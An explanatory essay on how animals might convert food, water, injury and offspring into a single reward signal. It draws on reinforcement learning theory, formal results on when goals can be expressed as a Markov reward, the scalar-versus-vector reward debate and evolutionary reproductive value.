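# Learning without a given reward: how food, water and offspring become one internal signal

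## What a reward is, and why natural environments do not supply one

Reinforcement learning studies how a learner can improve its behaviour by trial and error when its only feedback is a score. The field grew partly out of early experiments on animal learning, and it now underlies much of artificial intelligence and a leading account of how brains learn from food, drink and pain. Formally, the score is a single number called the reward, and the learner tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward.

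An animal in a field finds seeds, runs short of water, gets bitten, mates and feeds its young, but its environment does not score these events. If the animal learns in the way the theory describes, something in its body must first turn them into a number. Neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists and designers of artificial learners are still working out how bodies do this and whether they produce one number or several.

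### The learning loop, with one update in numbers

At each moment the learner is in some state, meaning whatever it can tell about its situation. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that may be negative and is very often zero. A reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to events and states. Because an action may bring reward only much later, the learner also estimates value, the total future reward it expects from a state or an action. Most versions of the theory discount later rewards, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number a little below one.

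Take a dog that lies in the hall when someone opens the fridge. The sound is the state, and the dog can stay put or walk to the kitchen. Suppose that past experience has left walking with a value of 2. The dog walks, and finds a person cutting cheese. It has eaten nothing yet, so the reward is 0, but waiting beside a person with cheese already has a value of 5. The learner now compares what it expected with what it has learned since:

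prediction error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action just taken)

With γ at 0.9, that is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. This difference is the reward prediction error, and the learner uses it to correct the old estimate by a small step. With a step size of 0.2, the value of walking rises from 2 to 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5. Then a piece of cheese falls, with a reward of 6. Nothing follows it, so the error is 6 − 5 = 1, and the value of waiting rises to 5.2. If no cheese had fallen, the error would have been −5 and the value would have dropped to 4. Over many evenings, the dog's expectation shifts earlier, from the cheese to the person and then to the sound of the fridge.

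All of this works because the example sets the value of a piece of cheese at 6. Reinforcement learning theory likewise takes the existence of a reward signal as given and does not address the processes that generate one, according to Barto (2012) in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. He counts this as a strength, since the same algorithms then work for elevators, backgammon and robots, with a different reward function each time. An engineer writes that function. In an experiment with a monkey, the scientist controls the liquid or food, but the monkey's body determines what it is worth to the monkey. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the classic picture as one of external rewards, such as a squirt of liquid or a chunk of food, under the experimenter's control.

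### The critic inside the body

The usual diagram of the loop has two boxes, an agent that sends actions and an environment that sends back states and rewards. The environment box contains a "critic", which works out the reward from the current situation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this picture "seriously misleading" for anyone applying it to animals, because it invites the reader to equate the agent with the animal and the environment with the world around it.

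They redraw it by splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the kitchen, the person and the cheese. The internal environment is everything inside the dog except the part that learns from reward: muscles, gut, sense organs, hormones, and the critic. When cheese reaches the tongue, the senses send signals inward, and the critic computes the reward of 6. In the other direction, the learning component now issues decisions, which the muscles turn into actions. Sutton and Barto's textbook draws the line in much the same place. A passage from it in the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns an animal's muscles, skeleton and sensory organs to the environment, and treats reward as external to the agent even though the body presumably computes it.

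The redrawing leaves the mathematics unchanged but clears up two confusions of vocabulary. Psychologists use "reward" for the cheese itself, and the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, whom Singh and colleagues quote, defines rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more". He would call the number that the critic sends a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward, and cheese, water, warmth and young are goods from which a body may or may not compute one. "Critic" also has two meanings. Many algorithms contain an "adaptive critic", which learns to predict future reward. In the dog's case, the adaptive critic holds the 2 and the 5, which change with experience, while the critic in the internal environment delivers the 6 by a rule the dog did not have to learn.

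Experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, which Barto recalls, give evidence that reward arises inside the animal. Animals that lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of certain places in the brain, even though it brings no food and meets no need. Barto lists other ways a body might generate reward: an outside event alone, such as a pat on the head; an outside event combined with a bodily condition, such as water during thirst; or inner activity alone, such as recalling a memory. The redrawn picture shows where the conversion into reward must happen, but not the rule by which the "critic in the body" computes it.

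### Events without a common unit

The critic cannot read a reward's value directly from the world. Animals can sense light and sound almost that directly. The eye, for example, has receptors that respond to a physically defined band of electromagnetic waves. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) points out that reward has no such receptor. Animals perceive rewarding things through all their senses, but no sense organ detects that those things are worth having. He concludes that a scientist can identify a reward only by its effect on behaviour, and that its value is the brain's own estimate of how useful it is for survival and reproduction.

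The things an animal needs or avoids also share no physical unit. Food is measured in grams, water in millilitres, warmth in degrees, injury by the amount of torn tissue and offspring by number. No law of nature determines how many millilitres of water make up for a wound. Energy can serve as a common unit for different foods, since fat and sugar both fuel the same muscles. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves survival and reproduction, have predicted much foraging behaviour from the net rate at which an animal takes in calories. But water and salt contain no calories, and calories don't measure the value of a mate. In the draft *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2014) surveys scientific uses of the phrase "common currency" and observes that this kind of work has made much less progress where calories compete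 with mating or avoiding predators.

The unit of reward is arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten would leave the same behaviour best. The ratios between rewards do affect behaviour, and the chemistry of the food does not set them. If a piece of cheese is worth 6 and a drink is worth 3, the cheese is worth two drinks, and that ratio decides what the dog does when it cannot have both. If the food reward alone were multiplied by ten, the dog might walk past a full bowl of water when it ought to drink. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, concludes from this that a body has to scale its rewards to a similar range, so that each wins the competition for action at least some of the time.

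A fixed table of rewards would not work either, because the same event can help one animal and harm another. A litre of water can save a person with severe dehydration, but for a marathon runner who has already drunk far too much, it dilutes the sodium in the blood further and may be fatal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) makes the same point about nutrients. A portion that brings a hungry organism nearer to its best internal state takes an overfed one further away, so the reward should change sign. *Efficient statistics, common currencies and the problem of reward-harvesting* (Montague and King-Casas, 2007) describes a lioness looking at two antelopes and a distant tree. The same light enters her eyes whatever her state, but she sees the nearer antelope when she is hungry, the shade when she is sated but overheated, and nothing that matters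 much when she is sated and cool.

An experiment by Mollenauer in 1971, which Barto retells, shows the same effect in rats. Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food, and hungry rats ran faster than rats that had eaten. One group trained while hungry and then ran the alley after eating. These rats slowed down immediately, before they could learn from eating the food that it was now worth less to them. The alley, the food and what the rats had learned were all unchanged, so the difference came from the state of their bodies.

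Barto writes the state as a pair, one part external and one part internal, and makes the reward a function of both. The environment can supply only the external part. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that reward functions change with life stage and social setting, so we can't safely assume one fixed function even for a single person.

### Why fitness cannot be the signal

Fitness, the success of an organism or strategy in leaving descendants, is arguably a natural quantity that puts food, water and offspring on a single scale. The biologist John Maynard Smith considered it a "genuinely one-dimensional scale", sounder than the economists' notion of utility. This makes fitness a candidate for the reward.

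Fitness is measured too late to serve as a reward. Singh and colleagues define a fitness function as a function of an entire life history that returns one number at the end, but a learner needs reward at each step, while it can still use it. An animal that lives for a year and makes one choice a minute, twelve hours a day, makes about 260,000 choices. It could not work out from a single number at the end which of them were good, and by then it would have no choices left to make. Grandchildren arrive later still. Biologists can calculate reproductive value, the expected future contribution of an animal in a given state to later generations, but they calculate it from a model, and the animal cannot sense it.

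An animal cannot learn from the encounter that matters most to its fitness, the one in which a predator kills it. It can learn caution only from events it survives, such as pain, a fright or a narrow escape. Its body must therefore attach negative reward to those events, even though none of them by itself reduces the number of its descendants.

A body could get closer to fitness by rewarding only births, with one unit for each offspring. Singh and colleagues call this a fitness-based reward. A young animal with this reward would get no guidance until its first litter, but it must learn to feed itself long before then. A reward for eating or exploring gives it something to learn from on its first day. Their argument involves two searches, one inside the other. Within a lifetime, the learner searches for behaviour that brings in reward. Across generations, an outer search by selection looks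 for reward functions whose learners end up with high fitness. Since the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates in the outer search, the best candidate can never do worse than it, and in their simulations the best candidate did better. The advantage depends on the learner's limits, because a learner that could foresee every consequence from the start would not need rewards for eating or play.

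This also answers a question that Barto takes up from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels: if evolutionary success is measured in descendants, why do people care about anything else? Barto's answer is that the taste of fat became attractive over many generations because it predicted descendants, much as the sound of the fridge becomes attractive within a life because it predicts cheese. Selection can build in only what stays reliable from one generation to the next, so sweetness can be innately rewarding, but animals have to learn where this year's fruit is.

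Reward can fail as a predictor of fitness, so that a learner is rewarded without any gain in fitness. Spurrett's examples include animals that work for sweeteners containing no nourishment and people who enjoy sex with contraceptives. Neither the animals nor the people are making a mistake in the learner's own terms, because the critic still delivers the reward.

Evolution therefore does not supply the missing number either. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, states the usual view that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led to intrinsic preferences of some kind. Animals whose critics happened to work left descendants, but selection gave no individual animal a signal to learn from. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that many theorists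 derive reward from set points, the levels at which the body holds quantities such as water or temperature, and then have to appeal to evolution to explain the set points. Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that evolution maximises anything. They argue that an organism has to be good enough to persist, and that no single scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. If they are right, fitness is even less useful as a learning signal, because a pass or fail at the end of a life carries less information than a score.

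### Three meanings of "common currency"

Biologists, economists and neuroscientists all say that animals need a common currency, but Spurrett's survey shows that they often mean different things by the term.

The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 of a common currency for behavioural decisions, by which they meant the scale of selection. An hour of feeding and an hour of guarding the nest are comparable on this scale because each changes the expected number of descendants, whether or not the animal can compare them. Economists mean a scale of choice. If an animal picks consistently among food, water and warmth, an observer can assign numbers to the options so that the animal always seems to take the one with the larger number. These numbers summarise the animal's behaviour and need not relate to fitness. Neuroscientists usually mean a brain signal, some activity that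 represents the worth of different goods on one scale and helps to produce the choice. Spurrett calls the first two "ultimate" currencies, since they describe a pattern in behaviour, and the brain signal a "proximal" one. He defines a proximal common currency as "a single, structured and integrated set of states that represents values", and requires that it play a part in selecting the action. A mechanism that produces sensible behaviour without such states does not qualify.

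His best case for keeping them apart is a sea slug. *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. Selection clearly favours this restraint, but the mechanism is a hormone, released during laying, that inhibits mouth movements, and nothing in the slug weighs a meal against its offspring. Clutch size in birds is a similar case. Many species lay close to the number of eggs that would give the parents the most surviving young over a lifetime, which involves a trade-off between this brood and later ones. Yet there is little reason to think that a bird could be trained with rewards to lay a different number. Both behaviours are good solutions on the scale of selection, but there is no sign of a brain signal that computes them.

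Consistent choice suggests, but does not prove, that the brain reduces competing goods to one signal. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied rats choosing between brain stimulation and tasty solutions, argued that orderly choice is possible only if the brain represents the utility of all competing goods on a single dimension. An animal's needs must indeed be reconciled somewhere on the way to the muscles, because it has one body and can go to only one place at a time. But a set of priorities could reconcile them, with thirst overriding hunger beyond some point and fear overriding both, as the egg-laying hormone overrides feeding in the slug. How much order such priorities could produce has to be tested, and a handful of overrides becomes a less plausible explanation the more finely an animal adjusts its choices to how much of each good it can get and how hard it is to get. Spurrett (2012),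 in *What is to be Done?*, argued that animals with limited means and competing uses for them face an economic problem even if nothing inside them represents economic quantities.

A brain might also have a sound value scale and still make choices that look inconsistent from outside. For instance, if the value it gives a meal falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that, it may favor a large late meal over a small early one while both are far off, then switch as the early meal draws near.

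The sense of "reward" that matters for reinforcement learning is the brain signal, because the prediction error adds a reward to one value and subtracts another, which makes sense only if all three are in the same unit. A brain that computes a single error from water at one moment and food at the next must first have converted both to that unit. Montague and King-Casas describe the prediction error as a "differential" currency that registers changes in worth rather than worth itself, and cite brain-imaging studies in which signals of this form followed juice, money and even unpleasant outcomes. A brain could instead run several learning loops in parallel, each with its own unit, and compare food with water at a later stage.

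## Formal theory: when several goals can be written as one number

A brain could put food and water into the same unit only if a single number can express the animal's goals. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly when it can. It depends mostly on what counts as the animal's state, especially whether the state includes how hungry and thirsty the animal is.

### Two claims about reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. The reward must be a scalar, a single number, rather than a list with separate entries for food and water. "Cumulative" means that rewards at different moments are added up, and "expected" means that the learner judges a gamble by its average total reward.

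*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder proposal that perception, memory, language and the other abilities we call intelligence arise because they help an agent to maximise reward. Its main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels about where they are, but it needs no separate goal for each skill. A footnote distinguishes this proposal, which concerns the abilities that grow out of pursuing any one goal, from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal.

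The example mostly leaves out the problem of several needs. A squirrel whose only reward was low hunger would have to learn that it must drink in order to keep eating, and if it died of thirst it could not learn from the mistake. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge where learning would come too late, as when a newborn gazelle runs from a lion. They also suggest that a squirrel would develop much the same abilities if it maximised survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain. If so, a squirrel's abilities are poor evidence about which reward it has, or whether it has only one. They note briefly that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

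Sutton does not tie the hypothesis to any particular reward. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the reward function of a general learning agent would be, and Sutton answered that it is arbitrary. In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for an animal "the reward is to avoid pain and to acquire pleasure". He added that part of the reward should also be for understanding the environment better. Two years earlier, he had discussed the hypothesis in public with the philosopher Julia Haas. Bilal Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports from that session that pleasure and pain are biological signals of reward which sometimes diverge from it, as when an athlete trains through pain, and that the two speakers disagreed about exactly how they relate to reward. Naming pleasure and pain does not explain how a drink and a cut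 can be measured on one scale.

### Three plans for a hungry and thirsty animal

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of food and 10 units short of water, and has time for only one of three plans. Plan A brings 10 units of food and no water, plan B brings 10 units of water and no food, and plan C brings 4 units of each.

The simplest way to get one number is a weighted sum, in which each unit of food has a fixed reward f and each unit of water a fixed reward w, neither of them negative and at least one above zero. Plan A yields 10f, plan B yields 10w and plan C yields 4f + 4w. Plan C yields at most 8 times the larger of f and w, while either A or B always yields 10 times the larger, so no choice of f and w makes the animal pick C.

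Yet C may well be the sensible plan, because doubling a shortfall often makes it more than twice as bad. One way to express this is to square each remaining shortfall and add the squares, so that a lower total is better.

| Plan | Food gained | Water gained | Shortfalls left | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 and 10 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 and 0 | 100 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 and 6 | 72 |

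An animal that minimises this total chooses C. It would even take a plan that brought 3 of each, for which the total is 49 + 49 = 98.

This rule also yields a single number, which the body can deliver bite by bite. The first unit of food cuts the squared shortfall from 100 to 81, so its reward is 19. The next three units give rewards of 17, 15 and 13, and the tenth would give only 1. Ignoring discounting, four units of food therefore give 64 and four of water give another 64, so plan C totals 128, against 100 for A or B. The weighted sum failed because it gave the same reward for the first bite as for the tenth, which a reward that depends on bodily state doesn't have to do. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of how bodies generate reward, builds on the same idea.

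A coin toss between A and B brings 5 of food and 5 of water on average, which is more of both than C brings. A learner that considered only average amounts would prefer the toss to C. But the hungry animal ends the day with a total of 100 whichever way the coin falls, because it gets what either A or B brings, not the average.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a limit on combining several rewards into one Markov reward, which depends only on the learner's latest state and action. Suppose a learner ranks plans by some rule that trades off the expected totals of its rewards. If a single Markov reward over the same states gives the same ranking, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A rule that no weighted sum can match therefore can't be replaced by any Markov reward over those states. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes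 four ways an animal might rank plans: by water, using food only to break ties; by whichever total is lower; by how many needs reach a set level; or by the amount of food, provided water reaches a minimum.

The theorem requires the single reward to rank all policies correctly, a policy being a rule for what to do in each state. Matching only the best policy is far easier, because for any fixed policy that makes a definite choice in each state, a designer can give a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it. Finding a reward function that fits an animal's behavior therefore shows little. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones too.

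They prove a similar result for caution. Many animals and people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. No Markov reward over the original states can make an agent cautious in this way about the total of another reward. A reward that also depends on bodily state can, as before. For the animal that is 10 short of food, a sure 5 leaves a squared shortfall of 25. The gamble leaves 100 if it fails and 1 if it succeeds, counting the surplus unit as an error of 1, so it averages 50.5. The animal is therefore cautious about food even though it maximises expected reward in the ordinary way.

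### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find every condition that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over histories. The ranking defines what the learner is after, but the learner may still make mistakes in pursuing it. Bowling and colleagues therefore do not count the well-known irrationality of human choices as a refutation. An animal's inconsistent choices in an experiment could likewise be mistakes in pursuing its goal.

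Completeness requires that every pair of options be ranked, with ties allowed. An animal meets this condition if, for any amount of seed and any amount of water, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference differs from having no ranking. If an animal is indifferent, adding a drop of water should make it prefer the water. If neither an extra drop nor an extra seed produces a preference, the animal may have no ranking of the two.

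Transitivity means that if an animal ranks seeds above water and water above salt, it must also rank seeds above salt. If it ranked salt above seeds instead, it could forever keep trading each good for one it preferred. No assignment of numbers could describe these preferences, because each good would need a higher number than itself.

Independence concerns choices between gambles. Suppose a thirsty animal prefers water to seeds, but a hawk may drive it off before it gets either. If the hawk is equally likely in both places, the risk should not change the preference. A goal that includes a minimum can break this rule, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible on average, provided that its water averages at least 5. It prefers a plan that brings 4 of food and 5 of water to one that brings 10 of food and no water, because the second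 misses the minimum. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the animal follows the plan it chose or a third plan, which brings 10 of water and no food. Mixed this way, the first plan averages 2 of food and 7.5 of water. The second averages 5 of each, so it now meets the minimum and brings more food than the first. The preference reverses, even though both plans were mixed with the same third plan at the same odds.

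Continuity requires that if an animal prefers a meal to a drink and a drink to nothing, then at some odds it is indifferent between a sure drink and a gamble between the meal and nothing. An animal that gives water strict priority has no such break-even point. Suppose its best outcome is a drink with ten seeds, the next a drink alone, and the worst ten seeds with no drink. A gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 0.1 per cent chance of the worst still brings slightly less water on average than the sure drink, so the animal turns it down. It prefers the gamble only when the best outcome is certain. Real animals seldom seem to behave this way, even when their lives are at stake, since they leave cover to eat and accept a small chance of meeting a predator.

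The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is new in Bowling and colleagues' paper and matters most for hunger and thirst. When the same event is placed before two different histories, it may shrink the difference in worth between them by some factor γ between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse it. A walk to the river meets this condition if the animal prefers berries to seeds with or without the walk, and the walk scales that preference by a factor that depends only on the walk. A drink can violate the condition. An animal that is 10 units short of both water and food ranks 10 units of water above 4 of food, since the water relieves 100 and the food 64. If it drinks 10 units beforehand, a second drink relieves nothing, while the food still relieves 64. The first drink has turned water's lead of 36 into a deficit of 64, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

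Ordinary satiety therefore breaks the fifth condition if the history includes only "drank" and "ate". Satiety meets the condition if the history also includes reserves, because drinking when 10 short of full and drinking when full are then different events, with rewards of 100 and 0.

### What the theorem proves

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward, together with a discount factor that may vary from event to event, ranks histories exactly as the goal does. They have also written the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

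The argument is short. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown in the 1940s that the first four conditions are equivalent to the existence of a utility, a number for each outcome whose average ranks all gambles correctly. Here the outcomes are whole histories. Write u(h) for the utility of a history h, and let the history in which nothing happens have utility 0. By the fifth condition, putting an event t first multiplies every difference in utility by γ(t). Comparing h with the empty history then gives u(t followed by h) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(h). Call u(t) the reward of the event, r(t), and the result is

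u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The value of a history is the reward for its first event plus the discounted value of the rest. A reinforcement learner uses the same relation when it compares its old estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

The first four conditions are enough to define a kind of reward, which is the amount by which each event raises the utility of everything so far. But to compute it, the body might have to remember its entire past. With the fifth condition, the latest experience is enough. In the example of the three plans, the animal's reserves replace that memory. Only how much the animal still lacks matters, not when or what it ate, and two numbers are enough to record this.

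An animal's ranking determines its rewards except for a common positive scale, so it fixes the ratios between the rewards for food and water in each bodily state. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) therefore compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to what the language is about. In this analogy, a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they refer to the same ranking.

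The theorem replaces a vague question about "all goals" with five more definite ones. Bowling and colleagues state explicitly that it neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. The theorem also does not show that a body that meets all five conditions computes r(t) anywhere.

### Tasks beyond any Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one version of their question, a designer names a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them equally good and every other policy worse.

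Their clearest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. For example, an animal might visit two sites every day, each with seeds and a pool, and have time only to eat or drink at each. It should eat at one and drink at the other, in either order. If both orders are best policies, then eating and drinking must be equally good at the first site, and also at the second. But then eating at both sites is also a best policy, and so is drinking at both. So no reward for eating and drinking at each site can make only the two acceptable policies best.

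Another of their tasks is to keep moving in any one direction on a grid when the state records only position. A third requires a particular action in a place the learner never reaches. Reward cannot enforce this because the learner never takes the action. Bowling and colleagues set this third case aside because they hold that two policies with identical consequences should count as equally good. They trace the problem with the two-site task to a violation of the fifth condition.

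These failures are common. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward or establishing that none exists.

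A single reward can express the two-site task if the state includes whether the animal is still hungry or still thirsty when it reaches the second site. The reward can then favour eating in the first case and drinking in the second. For the grid task, the state must include a memory of the last direction. Hunger and thirst need no special memory because they persist in the body until the animal eats or drinks.

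Another result is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Animals of one species are born in wet and dry years, in forests and gardens, and they inherit much of their reward function before they experience any of these conditions. The inherited reward may therefore have to be a compromise between environments, even if it accounts for every relevant fact about the body.

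Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what a learner could do, which they call modal, such as always being able to return to its starting point. They prove that a Markov reward typically cannot express such goals. An animal might similarly need to stay where it can still get back to water. A penalty for distance from the river would work in a familiar landscape, but it would mislead the animal if the river dried up or a flood cut off the path.

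### One number or a list

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies directly to Silver and colleagues. It argues that a learner with several needs should receive a vector, a list with one entry per objective. A bite might give 3 for food and 0 for water, and the learner would forecast each separately.

One of their arguments is that weighted sums can miss good compromises, like plan C, whatever fixed weights are used, and that no scalar reward can express strict priorities. They also point out that the exchange rate between needs changes with circumstances, since food is worth more to a hungry animal, and they think this limits any account with a single objective. In an online essay on the same dispute, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton told them after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

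The best answer from defenders of scalar reward is to include the body's reserves in the state. This handles both plan C and the moving exchange rate, since a scalar reward can depend on the state in any way. The move is reasonable because Silver and colleagues, like Sutton and Barto, count the body as part of the agent's environment. Hamidi and Deacon, who otherwise criticize scalar reward, concede that having several drives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, since the state can absorb weights that depend on context.

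Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley anticipate non-linear combinations of this kind and object that they make learning slow. If the reward depends on final totals, something outside the learner has to keep count, and the learner gets no reward until the end. This objection is weaker for a body than for a computer game, because the body already keeps count through its fat, blood sugar and blood concentration, and it can turn each change in total shortfall into reward as it happens. Abel and Ho describe a related formal approach by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues, in which a "stock-augmented" decision-maker can pursue goals such as keeping a running total within a range.

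Needs that work on different time scales are harder to combine. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues conclude that one reward signal could not combine them. Suppose that water loses half its value with every hour of delay, and food only a tenth. Water worth 10 now is better than food worth 8 now. If both come an hour later, the water is worth 5 and the food 7.2, so the delay alone reverses the ranking. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that no Markov combination of the separate rewards can satisfy a set of plausible axioms when discount factors may differ in this way. But he also gives a combination that works with only one extra parameter for each objective.

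Vectors make a learner more flexible. If it has kept separate forecasts of food and water, it can change its behaviour almost as soon as their relative value changes, while a learner that has only ever seen the sum may have to start again. Including the animal's reserves in the state helps the second learner, but it greatly increases the number of states. With 50 places and 11 levels each of food and water, there are 6,050. An animal that learned about each one separately would know where to drink when slightly thirsty but have to learn it again when very thirsty. In practice it would generalise. Sutton told Patel that a learner also learns from all its sensations, not only from reward, and uses them to build a model of what follows what. An animal that remembers where the river is can therefore go there to drink without having been rewarded for it at its present level of thirst. Vamplew,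 Foale and Dazeley acknowledge, however, that vector methods generally need more computation.

A learner that receives a list of rewards still has to choose between them. Those who propose such a list give the learner a utility function that turns its forecasts into a single ranking before it acts. They therefore also reduce several goals to one number, but they do it inside the learner, while supporters of a single reward do it before the reward reaches the learner. A learner that combines goals internally has to do so before it plans. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can collect a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. Each situation has its own best route. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. A brain with separate learning systems for food and water would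 face the same difficulty if it merged only the movements they recommended.

### Goods without a ranking

Accounting for bodily reserves does not help if two goods cannot be ranked in any state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise this possibility against completeness, the first of the five conditions. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Anyone who writes down a reward function assumes that such comparisons always have an answer. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to recognize this assumption and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not ask the field to give up reward.

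The objection has less force for an animal choosing between two paths than it has in ethics, because the animal will take one path whether or not it ranks them. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly mild conditions, preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked can still have a utility function. This function respects every strict preference, but it also ranks the pairs that the preferences leave open. A learner with a single reward number could therefore act consistently with an incomplete set of goals, but its rewards could not show which pairs the goals leave unranked. Anyone who read those rewards as a record of its goals would find rankings that the goals do not contain.

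In a critique that first appeared in 2025, Hamidi and Deacon examine the three dogmas from an evolutionary perspective. They distinguish two levels of goals. The upper level is self-persistence, which means surviving long enough to replicate. The lower level contains the many goals that serve it, such as finding nutrients or keeping temperature, acidity and salt within bounds. Even a bacterium has several of these. They argue that the reward hypothesis fails at both levels, for different reasons.

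They think completeness fails at the upper level because no single scale ranks the organisms that persist. This is not an adequate reply to Bowling and colleagues, whose conditions concern one agent's ranking of its own possible histories. A grasshopper may be able to rank its own meals and dangers even if no scale ranks grasshoppers against grass.

Their argument about the lower level is stronger. Many bodily quantities have lethal limits, so Hamidi and Deacon regard a drive as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping the risk to survival within a set limit, which can violate independence in the same way as the minimum on average water did. Such a goal may also require a random policy. If foraging carries a 2 per cent risk of death, resting carries none and the limit is 1 per cent, the best policy is to forage with a probability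 of one half. Under a scalar reward, at least one of the best policies is always non-random, so the random policy cannot be uniquely best.

Whether this counts against scalar reward in animals depends on whether they have budgets of that kind. A lethal limit is not such a budget because it applies to the actual level of water in the body, not to an average, so a reward that depends on reserves can attach a very large penalty to reaching it. An animal could also accept more risk when the food is worth more to it. It would then forage when hungry and rest when full, and might forage half the time without any randomness. To distinguish this animal from one with a fixed risk budget, an observer would have to hold its reserves steady and offer better food at a higher risk. It would accept if the food were good enough, whereas an animal with a fixed budget would refuse to exceed it for any food.

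## Evolutionary theory: comparing food, water and offspring by their effect on descendants

In formal theory, the exchange rates between food, water and offspring can be anything as long as they are consistent. An animal that always abandoned its litter for a berry could meet all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, although it would leave few descendants. Evolutionary biologists work out which exchange rates would lead to the most descendants. They estimate how many descendants a meal, a drink or a night with the young adds on average, and use this to predict which of the three an animal in a given condition should put first.

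### Reproductive value

The geneticist Ronald Fisher introduced reproductive value in 1930, in a formula for individuals of different ages. Borgstede, in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, writes it as a sum over the remaining years of life:

v(x) = F(x)/λ + P(x)F(x+1)/λ² + P(x)P(x+1)F(x+2)/λ³ + …

Here F is the number of offspring an animal has on average at each age, P is its chance of surviving from one age to the next, and λ is the factor by which the population grows each year. In a growing population, offspring born later count for less because they make up a smaller share of it. If the population is steady, λ is 1 and the formula gives the expected number of offspring. An animal that has one offspring a year for three years, with an even chance of surviving each winter, is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 in its first year and 1 in its last.

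Reproductive value is the unit of McNamara and Houston's common currency, the scale on which selection compares actions. For this purpose, age is only one part of an animal's state. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, also allow energy reserves, body temperature, the condition of the immune system, the number of young and the size of the territory. In the simplest version, an animal's reproductive value is the number of surviving offspring it can expect from now on, provided it acts as well as possible:

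V(x,t) = max over actions of [offspring now + survival probability × expected V(x′,t+1)]

The animal is in state x at time t. "Offspring now" means the young it produces before time t+1 that are still alive then. The survival probability is the animal's own, and x′ is its state at t+1 if it survives. Since x′ may depend on chance, the equation uses the average of V over the possible states. "Max" means the animal takes the action that makes the bracket largest. A dead animal has a value of 0, so death adds nothing to the second term. The equation appears in this form in *A theoretical model for host-controlled regulation of symbiont density*, where the state is an animal's energy reserves and the density of the organisms living inside it.

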